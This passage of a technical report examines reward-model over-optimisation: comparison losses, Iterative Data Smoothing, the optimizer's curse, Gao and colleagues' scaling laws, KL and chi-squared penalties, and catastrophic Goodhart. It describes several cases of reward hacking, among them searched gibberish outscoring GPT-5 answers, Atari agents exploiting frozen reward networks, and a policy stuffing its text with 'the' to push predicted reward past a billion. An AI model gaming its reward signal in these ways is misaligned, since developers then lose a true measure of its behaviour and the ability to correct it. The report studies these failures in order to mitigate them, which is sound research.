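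The drift also has exceptions that matter for reward networks. When Kang and colleagues altered pictures of digits to mislead a classifier, the signal inside the network grew instead of shrinking, and the outputs moved further from the constant. Another network, which estimated people's ages from photographs, drifted towards the average age when the photographs were blurred. But it gave higher and higher ages when noise was added, even though the noise was not designed to mislead it. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unusual input can contain a large amount of whatever feature a network has learned to respond to, and the score then rises as the input becomes less like the training data.

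For language models, the constant may come from only part of the data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained reward models to output 1 for correct answers to factual questions and 0 for incorrect ones. They called a question unfamiliar if the original language model lacked the knowledge to answer it. Half the answers to familiar questions were correct, while the answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct for one reward model and all incorrect for another. On new unfamiliar questions, the first model's predictions moved towards 1 and the second's towards 0. The labels on unfamiliar training questions can therefore determine whether a reward model scores answers to other unfamiliar questions too high or too low. In later experiments with longer answers, they found that overestimated rewards harmed policy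 training more than underestimated ones.

Both sets of reward experiments used numerical labels. A network trained on comparisons has no single best constant score, because its loss depends only on the differences between scores. If it reverted to a constant on unfamiliar answers, it would give them all similar scores, but the training objective would not determine how high those scores were.

### Comparisons have no ceiling

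With numerical labels, squared error penalizes a score above the label as much as one equally far below it. If a success has the label 1, a score of 7 adds 36 to the squared error. Training on comparisons has no such penalty for high scores. Its loss is −log σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's. Even after the preferred answer is ahead, this loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

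| Gap in favour of the preferred answer | Predicted chance that it wins | Loss | Fall in loss per unit of extra gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

As the gap between the winning and losing scores grows, the loss approaches 0 but never reaches it, so no finite gap is best. The best-fitting score for an answer that has won its only comparison is therefore plus infinity.

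Only disagreement in the labels stops the gap between two scores from growing. If A beats B in 731 of 1,000 comparisons, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1, because σ(1) = 0.731. Raising the gap to 4 would lower the loss on the 731 wins but raise it to about 4 on each of the 269 defeats, so the average loss would rise from 0.58 to 1.09.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates the problem with a three-armed bandit, which is a choice among three options, called arms. Arm 1 has a true reward of 1, and arms 2 and 3 have true rewards of 0. The data compare arm 1 with arm 2 a thousand times, but with arm 3 only once. The thousand comparisons give a fairly accurate estimate of the gap between arms 1 and 2. Arm 3 has a 0.27 probability of winning its single comparison. If it wins, its best-fitting score is infinitely far above arm 1's, and a policy that picks the highest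 score will pick arm 3, despite its true reward of 0.

More data of the same kind don't help. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any number of comparisons above 500, there is a three-armed bandit for which the fitted reward is arbitrarily bad with probability at least 0.09. In their construction, each of the n comparisons involves arm 3 with probability 1/n. The chance that exactly one does is about 0.37, and the chance that arm 3 then wins is 0.27, so both happen with probability about 0.10. The risk grows with the number of arms. If ten worthless arms each meet arm 1 once, the chance that at least one of them wins is about 0.96.

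Comparisons between written answers are closer to arm 3 than to arm 2. Most answers appear only a few times, and when raters rank several answers to one prompt, the top answer wins all its comparisons. A model that could score each answer separately would fit such data best by making the gaps between scores infinite nearly everywhere. Real reward models can't quite do that because they score all answers with the same weights, so a change that inflates one score also affects others.

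Training also stops long before any gap becomes infinite. As the last column of the table shows, the push to widen a gap fades as the gap grows. Under gradient descent with small, equal steps, a gap takes about 145 times as many steps to reach 10 as to reach 5. Zhu and colleagues point out that stopping early also affects the ranking. If all arms start with the same score, their order after one step over the whole dataset depends on wins minus defeats. Suppose arm 1 wins 731 of its thousand comparisons with arm 2 and loses its only comparison with arm 3. The totals are 461 for arm 1, −462 for arm 2 and 1 for arm 3. Arm 1 therefore ranks first, although full training would put arm 3 on top. This may be why reward models usually do best after a single pass through the data. Ouyang and colleagues had noticed that further passes could make predictions on new comparisons worse.

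Iterative Data Smoothing, the remedy Zhu and colleagues propose, allows longer training by changing the labels as well as the network. Each label starts at 1 for the winner. After each pass, it moves a fraction β of the way towards the probability that the network currently predicts:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × σ(gap)

For a pair with thousands of comparisons, the network learns the right score gap before the labels have changed much. For a pair with one comparison, the network has barely changed and still predicts about 0.5, so the label moves towards 0.5. With β = 0.2, the label falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.82 and 0.76 over three passes. It falls before it can push the gap far, so the rarely compared answer stays near its starting score.

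Zhu and colleagues show that the balance is temporary. If the process runs forever, it can settle only when every pair, even one with plenty of data, has a gap of 0 and a label of 0.5. Their guarantee covers only an intermediate period, after the common pairs have been learned and before their gaps shrink back toward 0, so someone still has to decide when to stop.

In bandits with 10 and 20 arms and only 60 comparisons, smoothing found the best arm. Ordinary training did not, and neither did an older method that subtracts more from the scores of rarely compared arms. This experiment used a single random seed. The researchers also trained reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters on comparisons of chatbot answers, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while the loss with smoothing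 kept falling. When policies were trained on the ordinary models, their true reward fell after a few thousand steps, while the true reward of policies trained on the smoothed models kept rising. These runs used β = 0.7, which is too large for the guarantee to apply, so the bandit theory supports the result only loosely. Smoothing also can't correct a bias that appears in thousands of comparisons, because it treats frequent labels as reliable.

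### Scores for strange text

Measurements on recent reward models show that they generally do not overrate unfamiliar text, although these mechanisms suggest they might. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models, all but one from the top twenty of the RewardBench ranking, with a question asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer, between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens per model, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code. Few tokens scored high, and words with positive meanings tended to score higher. When they searched through longer answers with one of the models, meaningless strings of programming terms scored low, whether the question asked for the best thing ever or the worst.

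The highest-scoring results were less reassuring when the researchers scored thousands of concepts from Wikipedia instead of tokens. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach". Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. For the question about the worst thing ever, this was true of eight of the ten models even after the researchers adjusted for how positive or negative the words were. Christian and colleagues suspect that the preference comes from the original language models, which learned to predict common words.

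Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, compared how reward models score random text and text selected for high scores. They tested two models with eight billion parameters each, one built on Llama, which had ranked first on RewardBench 2, and one built on Qwen. For 100 prompts, they compared the scores of answers written by GPT-5, sequences of 2,048 random tokens, and gibberish found by two variants of an automated search for high scores.

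| Answer | Average score, Llama version | Average score, Qwen version |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-5 | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Gibberish, first search | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Gibberish, second search | 43.78 | 14.81 |

Random tokens almost never outscored GPT-5's answers. The gibberish from the second search outscored them in all 800 attempts on the Llama version, by an average of 26 points. In any reward model trained on comparisons, only the difference between two scores is meaningful. Taken literally, a difference of 26 means raters would choose the gibberish over GPT-5's answer all but once in about 200 billion comparisons. Even if the model's unit is much too small, rescaling the scores by any positive number would still rank the gibberish above GPT-5's answer.

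Text unlike the training data therefore did not automatically get a high score from either model. The overrated texts are rare, and finding them took optimisation against the score. They can also be hard to recognise from the score of only one part. Zhang and colleagues truncated the gibberish from the first search at various points and scored what was left with the Llama version. The first 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, well below GPT-5's answers. Adding the remaining 256 tokens raised the score above 30.

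## How optimising a policy turns scoring errors into over-optimisation

In the gibberish experiments, random text almost never outscored a good answer, and it took a search for high scores to find text that did. Training a policy on a reward network is also a search for high scores, and so is drawing many answers and keeping the one that scores best. Both methods find scoring errors even though neither is designed to, because a high score can come from a good answer or from a large positive error.

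### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose a reward network scores a million answers, each with a true reward of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each score has an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. The scores are right on average, and about two-thirds of them are within 0.2 of the true reward. But the largest of a million such errors is about 0.97 on average, so the highest-scoring answer scores about 1.47, which is above the maximum possible reward of 1, even though its true reward is still 0.5.

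| Answers scored | Largest error, on average | Winning score | Winner's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.97 | 1.47 | 0.50 |

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the option with the highest estimate "chosen" and the option with the highest true value "best". Then

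estimate(chosen) − true(chosen) ≥ estimate(chosen) − true(best) ≥ estimate(best) − true(best)

The first step holds because no option is truly worth more than the best one, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. The last quantity is the error on one fixed option, which averages zero, so the error on the chosen option averages at least zero. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed or independent.

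Correlation between the errors affects the size of the curse. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the decision maker picks an option with a high estimate. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the chosen option's estimate is right on average.

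A reward network gives similar scores to similar answers, so its errors are correlated. A million answers contain far fewer than a million independent errors, which means selection alone would have a smaller effect than the table shows. But shared errors are easier for a policy to learn to exploit. If the network overrates every answer that flatters the user, it rewards a general habit of flattery, whereas an error on a single answer helps only a policy that happens to write that answer.

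The errors also tend to be larger on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose 990 of 1,000 answers resemble the training data and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The other ten are unusual, with errors three times as large, and all 1,000 have the same true reward. One of the ten unusual answers gets the top score more than three-quarters of the time. Best-of-n always samples from the starting policy, so unusual answers stay rare. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to produce more answers like the top-scoring one, which moves it towards inputs where the network has the least data.

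### When selection wastes effort and when it does harm

In these examples, selection did no damage because all the answers were equally good. When answers differ in quality, selecting for a noisy score usually picks better ones, though not as much better as the score suggests. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, using a classification that Manheim and Garrabrant proposed in 2018. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

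Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise that averages zero, and both are normally distributed. If m is the average true reward, an answer with score s has an expected true reward of

m + (s − m) × Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. An answer that scores 4 above average then has an expected true reward 2 above average, so half the predicted gain is real. With noisier scores, the real share is smaller, but selecting for higher scores always raises the expected true reward.

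Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of correction, mixing each estimate with a prior guess. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions. The correction also has a limited effect on a policy. If the noise is equally large for all answers, shrinking every score by half makes the expectations accurate but leaves the order unchanged, so the policy still favours the same answer.

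Gao and colleagues observed true reward falling as predicted reward rose. This model cannot produce that result, so either the noise had a different distribution or something else was involved. They think the main cause was extremal Goodhart, in which a pattern that holds in the training data no longer holds outside it.

Their example is answer length. Suppose all the training answers have between 50 and 200 words, and within that range each extra 100 words raises the true reward by 1. A network that learns this rule has no error on its training data. But the true reward peaks at 300 words and then falls by 1 for every further 100 words, because the answers become padded. If a policy optimised against this network writes 800-word answers, its predicted reward is 8 and its true reward is −2. The example has no noise, and collecting more labels for short answers wouldn't help. Gao and colleagues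 had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

### Agents that exploited frozen rewards

An early demonstration came from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on nine games using expert demonstrations and comparisons between short clips of play. In most runs a program made the comparisons from the game's real score, so the labels were accurate. The researchers blacked out the score display so the reward network couldn't read it. The learned rewards matched the true ones reasonably well in most games.

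They then ran a relearning test, training a new agent on the frozen reward network from the most successful run in each game. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while labels were still coming in, even though its reward network was already finished. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where its predicted reward rose dramatically while its game score plummeted.

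The rising predicted reward shows that these agents were successfully optimising the learned reward, rather than simply stuck. The curves show only one run per game, so they don't indicate how often this happens.

The original agents had trained on the same kind of network without lasting harm. When they started to exploit an error, clips of that behaviour appeared among the comparisons, the behaviour was labelled as bad, and the network's score for it fell. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward network. Even with new labels, performance sometimes dropped for a while as predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

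### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues studied how far a policy can be optimised before its true reward starts to fall. Using human raters would have required a huge number of labels, so they treated the six-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons between answers. They kept 10 per cent for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n with n up to 60,000, and scored the results with the gold model.

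The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward, measured from the starting policy's average, closely followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

with separate values of α and β for each method. In the first formula, α is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and β determines how quickly that gain wears away. In the second, α is the gold reward at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero, and β again controls the decline. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes to the policy.

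Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height is β times that distance. The table uses made-up coefficients to show the shapes of the two curves, so it can't be used to judge which method is better.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Best-of-n, α = 1, β = 0.25 | Reinforcement learning, α = 1, β = 0.5 |
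|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 1.23 |

With these numbers, best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing among about 147 answers. It loses all its gain at 16 nats, but getting there would take about 24 million answers. Reinforcement learning peaks at about 7.4 nats and loses all its gain at about 55. Its decline is more gradual, but training can continue that far.

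Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They could not find an equally good formula for the proxy reward. They attribute part of the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart and most of β to extremal Goodhart, but this is an interpretation of the curves that they did not test separately.

These curves average over many prompts, and the curve for a single prompt can look different. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among a hundred answers, a description of a tornado had the highest proxy score, 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, one about potholes had the highest proxy score, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's.

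### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave better results. As their size grew, β for reinforcement learning fell smoothly while α hardly changed. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to about 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79, so a modest reduction in β allows much more optimisation before the peak.

More data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of all sizes did little better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different ones gave 0.655. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to pass the threshold, but Gao and colleagues caution that this contradicts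 some of their other internal findings and may be peculiar to this experiment.

In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", policy size made less difference than the researchers had expected. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The comparison covered only these two sizes. The researchers also expected their policies to be too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for policies that could.

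The formulas also suggest why fresh labels helped in the Atari games. Suppose engineers divide a training run of distance d into k equal stages and train a new proxy on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is βd ln k higher than with one proxy. In the reinforcement learning example, a run of distance 7.4 gains no gold reward with one proxy but gains about 5.1 with four stages, because each stage stops before its peak. This estimate is probably too optimistic. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on new feedback slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

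*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies three alternatives to a rise followed by a fall in true reward for methods such as best-of-n. True reward can keep rising, fall from the beginning, or fall at first and then rise. A short trial that shows an early gain or loss therefore can't establish whether more optimisation would raise or lower true reward.

### Tasks with answers that can be checked

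The gold model is a convenient substitute for human judgement, but it is also a learned reward with its own errors. Mathematics avoids this problem because the final answer is either right or wrong. In one informal experiment, language models wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a standard collection, and classifiers learned from about 15,000 pairs to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The classifiers then chose the solution they scored highest out of n for other problems in the collection. As n grew, the share of chosen solutions with the right final answer often rose and then fell. The classifiers had trained on the same kind of problem, so selection alone exposed their errors.

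A learned reward is unnecessary when a program can check every answer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules wherever possible, because they resist exploitation, and learned reward models for questions such as creative writing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that DeepSeek used no neural reward models when training its reasoning model on reasoning tasks, because it had found them open to exploitation in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

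They still needed a learned reward for helpfulness, so they trained one on 66,000 comparisons, choosing the data so that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths. Even so, the predicted reward rose during training while the policy's results on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, got worse. To limit this, they used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in a final stage.

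The Codeforces result is weaker evidence of errors in the reward model than it looks, because the model was supposed to predict helpfulness on general questions, and contest programming is a different skill. A policy could become more helpful and worse at programming even if its reward had no errors. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the decline to biases in the reward model, but the graph alone is consistent with either explanation.

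### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A network's average error says little about how it will behave under optimisation, because strong optimisation uses only its highest scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out which errors matter most. They measure an answer's true reward by its rank among the starting policy's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The network's scores also run evenly from 0 to 1, but it may put the answers in the wrong order. Write g(u) for the true rank of an answer with score u. Training with a KL penalty makes an answer with score u more likely by a factor proportional to e^(u/τ), where a smaller τ means stronger optimisation. The chance that the trained policy's answer beats one from the starting policy is then

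win rate = ∫ g(u) e^(u/τ) du / ∫ e^(u/τ) du, with both integrals running from 0 to 1

The exponential gives the highest scores far more weight than the rest. At τ = 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of answers receives 63 per cent of the policy's probability, and at τ = 0.02 it receives 99 per cent. The KL divergence depends only on τ, so we can compare different networks at the same distance from the starting policy. The table gives the formula's results for three networks.

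| KL divergence (nats) | Perfect order | Top half in reverse order | Bottom 90% in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.65 | 81% | 63% | 49% |
| 1.30 | 90% | 60% | 64% |
| 2.91 | 98% | 52% | 97% |

The network that reverses the ranking of the top half of answers produces an over-optimisation curve. The policy improves at first because the network correctly separates good answers from bad ones, but stronger optimisation makes the policy favour the worst of the good answers. The network that reverses the ranking of the bottom 90 per cent misjudges most pairs of answers, but a policy trained hard on it does almost as well as one trained on a perfect reward.

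Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward model mainly needs to tell excellent answers from merely good ones. Their examples support this only if no bad answer gets into the top-scoring group, because the formula depends on the true quality of the answers the network scores highest. A network could rank every excellent answer correctly and still fail if it scored a repeated stock phrase above them all.

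They tested the idea with rubrics that one language model wrote and another applied. Rubrics written from the prompt alone agreed with the judge, GPT-4.1, on 66.2 per cent of pairs of weaker answers but only 40.3 per cent of pairs of stronger ones. Ties counted as wrong, so 40.3 per cent isn't necessarily worse than guessing. They then showed the rubric writer pairs of strong answers and asked it to add criteria that separated them. In one medical case, two answers had tied until the model added a criterion about recommending urgent imaging. With four such pairs per prompt, agreement on pairs of stronger answers rose to 49.2 per cent.

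Policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Refining the rubrics on several varied pairs of strong answers delayed the decline considerably but did not prevent it. On health questions, the win rate against a stronger model rose from 21.7 to 34.4 per cent. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the answers, so its preferences contributed to that gain. The policy's score on HealthBench also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351. HealthBench's criteria come from medical experts, which suggests that some of the improvement was real.

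### What newer measurements add

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. Suppose the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then no policy that learns from M comparisons and stays within K nats of the starting policy can gain more than

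σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The two terms are separate limits. Moving K nats can't gain more than σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. And M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant one among them. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly, just as the largest error did in the first table. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

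The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, against 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. A curve based on ln M did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, so the exact form is uncertain, but the growth is clearly slow, at least in this setting. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and did not train new policies. The result implies that an engineer who collects ten times as many comparisons can safely allow only a slightly larger KL divergence.

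Accuracy on a fixed test set is also a poor guide to how well a reward will hold up when a policy is optimised against it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, some by reasoning before giving a verdict and others by giving only the verdict. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model, which had 32 billion parameters and had learned from votes on Reddit. Yet policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Further training could also make a judge less useful for training policies, even as its accuracy rose. One reasoning judge produced a better policy when it was 79.2 per cent accurate than when it had reached 82.3 per cent.

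Larger judges helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With reasoning judges of the same size, a policy with eight billion parameters reached a higher peak than one with four billion, but it peaked around step 130 instead of step 320. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier finding that policy size hardly mattered, because that finding was based on KL divergence instead of training steps.

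The gold model's verdicts call for some caution. It gave only verdicts, so it may have shared preferences with the verdict-only judges. When a different language model compared stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the verdict-only side's stories in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from a policy's most highly rated version began with the same line. The gold score can therefore rise even when the stories have a fault that anyone reading several of them would notice.

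Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy directly on comparisons, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports a similar decline when such policies move far from their starting point.

When agents operate computers, a program can check whether they completed the task, so the check doesn't depend on a gold model. *SeekJudge* (2026) compares three learned judges in this setting, each used to train an agent for 75 steps. With CUAJudge, the agent's pass rate rose by 25.0 percentage points more according to the judge than according to the program. The gap was 4.2 points with SeekJudge and 2.9 with OS-Themis, which passed fewer attempts than the program did throughout training. Such a gap doesn't mean that true performance fell. With OS-Themis, the pass rate rose by 7.9 points according to the judge and by about 5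 according to the program.

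## Heavy-tailed errors, capped scores and limits on policy drift

The usual safeguard against over-optimisation is a penalty on moving away from the starting policy. Instead of the predicted reward alone, training maximises

average predicted reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the starting policy and β is the price of each nat. The reasoning is that a reward network makes small errors on answers like those it learned from, so a policy that keeps writing such answers should get reliable scores. Some developers adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target.

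The policy that maximises this objective generates each answer y with probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r̂(y)/β). In the three-answer example from the start of this report, the network scores A (true reward 1) and B (−1) correctly, but it gives C a score of 7 instead of −3. The starting policy generates C once in a thousand tries.

| β | Share of answers that are C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
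| 4 | 0.6% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 42% | −0.80 |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | −2.99 |

A strong penalty keeps C rare but also keeps the policy writing B. Always writing A would earn 1, but no value of β raises the average above 0.37.

Gao and colleagues tried several KL penalties in their experiments with a gold reward model. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. It made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping training early would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. In image generation, *iADD* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. A KL penalty reduced exploitation of the reward, but the penalised policy did not match the paper's own method, which has no such penalty.

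### When a small KL divergence is no protection

How much a KL limit restrains the average score depends on how quickly very high scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. Financial returns are a standard example. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and so is any distribution with a maximum.

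Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL limit gives no protection when scores are heavy-tailed. For any average score, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy exceeds that score while staying within that divergence.

Suppose the starting policy's answer has a 1/t² chance of scoring above t, for any t of at least 1. The table shows what happens when a policy writes answers that score above some threshold more often and otherwise behaves as before.

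| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, before | Chance of exceeding it, after | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | about 20 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | about 20 | 0.00015 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.000001% | about 20 | 0.0000002 |

Scores above a threshold average twice the threshold here, so the average score rises by 20. It would rise by about 10 even if every such answer only just passed the threshold. The KL divergence falls because it depends on the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become. In the second row, the extreme answers are ten million times as likely as before, but the logarithm of ten million is only 16, and it applies to just 0.001 per cent of the answers. If the extreme share shrinks a little more slowly than the threshold grows, the average score rises without limit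 while the KL divergence still goes to zero.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that the average of a light-tailed quantity can't move far when the KL divergence is small. So if the true reward is light-tailed and the network's errors make the predicted reward heavy-tailed, some policies with a small KL divergence have an enormous predicted reward but a true reward no better than the starting policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

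They found that the outcome is much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. In that case, if the true reward has no upper limit, the best policy's average true reward grows without limit as β falls towards zero. This is an extreme version of selection with normally distributed noise, where part of every gain in score is real.

The tail of the error matters in the same way when a system keeps only answers that score above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536, giving the true reward twice the standard deviation of the error in most cases. With normal errors, the true reward of the chosen option kept rising. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it typically rose until n reached a hundred or a thousand and then fell. With an extremely heavy-tailed error (a Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance), selection barely increased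 the true reward at any n.

These theorems show that bad policies exist within the KL limit, but not that training will find them. To test whether it would, Kwa and colleagues treated a small reward model's score as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed error, a bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the penalty during training to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through, the policy wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than normal. Later, its answers filled up with the word and its predicted reward passed one billion. They note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

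### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, while the shape of Starling's distribution was ambiguous. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model also looked roughly normal, with the longer tail on the low side.

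Random sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also used an automated search that changes tokens to raise the score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24 on Starling, while the chat model's own texts averaged −0.33. The chat model's probability of writing that sequence is about e^(−1,340). A policy that wrote it 1 per cent of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and raise its average score by only 0.026. For the same divergence, best-of-n could choose among about 1.7 million ordinary answers, which would raise the average score far more.

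This is good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in Starling, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a stronger search might find higher scores. In a different reward model, 2,048-token strings of gibberish scored an average of 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. But a high score alone doesn't make a tail heavy, because the text must also be likely enough under the original policy. The sequence that scored 2.24 had a negative log-probability of about 10 nats per token. At that rate, a policy that wrote a 2,048-token string 1 per cent of the time would diverge from the original by about 200 nats, and its average score would probably rise by less than one point.

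A reward model that takes texts of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum and, strictly speaking, can't be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if its scores get large enough and a heavy-tailed curve fits them over the range they cover. The predicted reward can't grow forever, but it could still far exceed any value the true reward could reach.

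If reward models are light-tailed, something other than heavy tails must explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because errors are not independent of the true reward, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Even unbiased, light-tailed errors can defeat selection if they depend on the true reward. In one of their examples, the true reward is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The network scores every answer correctly except those with a true reward between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. An error of 6 on one of these mediocre answers is about a million times as likely as a true reward of 6. Very high scores therefore go almost entirely to mediocre answers, and the average true reward of the selected answers never gets past 1.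 (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the better mediocre answers need smaller errors to pass the threshold.)

A KL penalty does not correct errors like these. A network that keeps giving higher scores to longer answers makes the same kind of error, even without extreme scores.

### Penalties that charge more for rare answers

One proposed replacement for the KL divergence is the chi-squared divergence, which is the sum over all answers y of

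π₀(y) × (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)²

The chi-squared divergence grows with the square of how much likelier an answer has become, while the KL divergence uses only the logarithm. In all three rows of the table for the 1/t² example, the chi-squared divergence is about 100, so moving the policy to rarer and more extreme answers no longer reduces the divergence.

The chi-squared divergence also limits how much a network's errors can matter. For any policy,

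average error ≤ √((1 + χ²) × mean squared error on the starting policy's answers)

where the average error ignores signs. In the three-answer example, the only error is 10 points on C, which appears once in a thousand tries, so the mean squared error is 0.1. If a policy always writes C, 1 + χ² is 1,000 and the limit is √100 = 10, which is exactly its error. The KL divergence of the same policy is only 6.9 nats.

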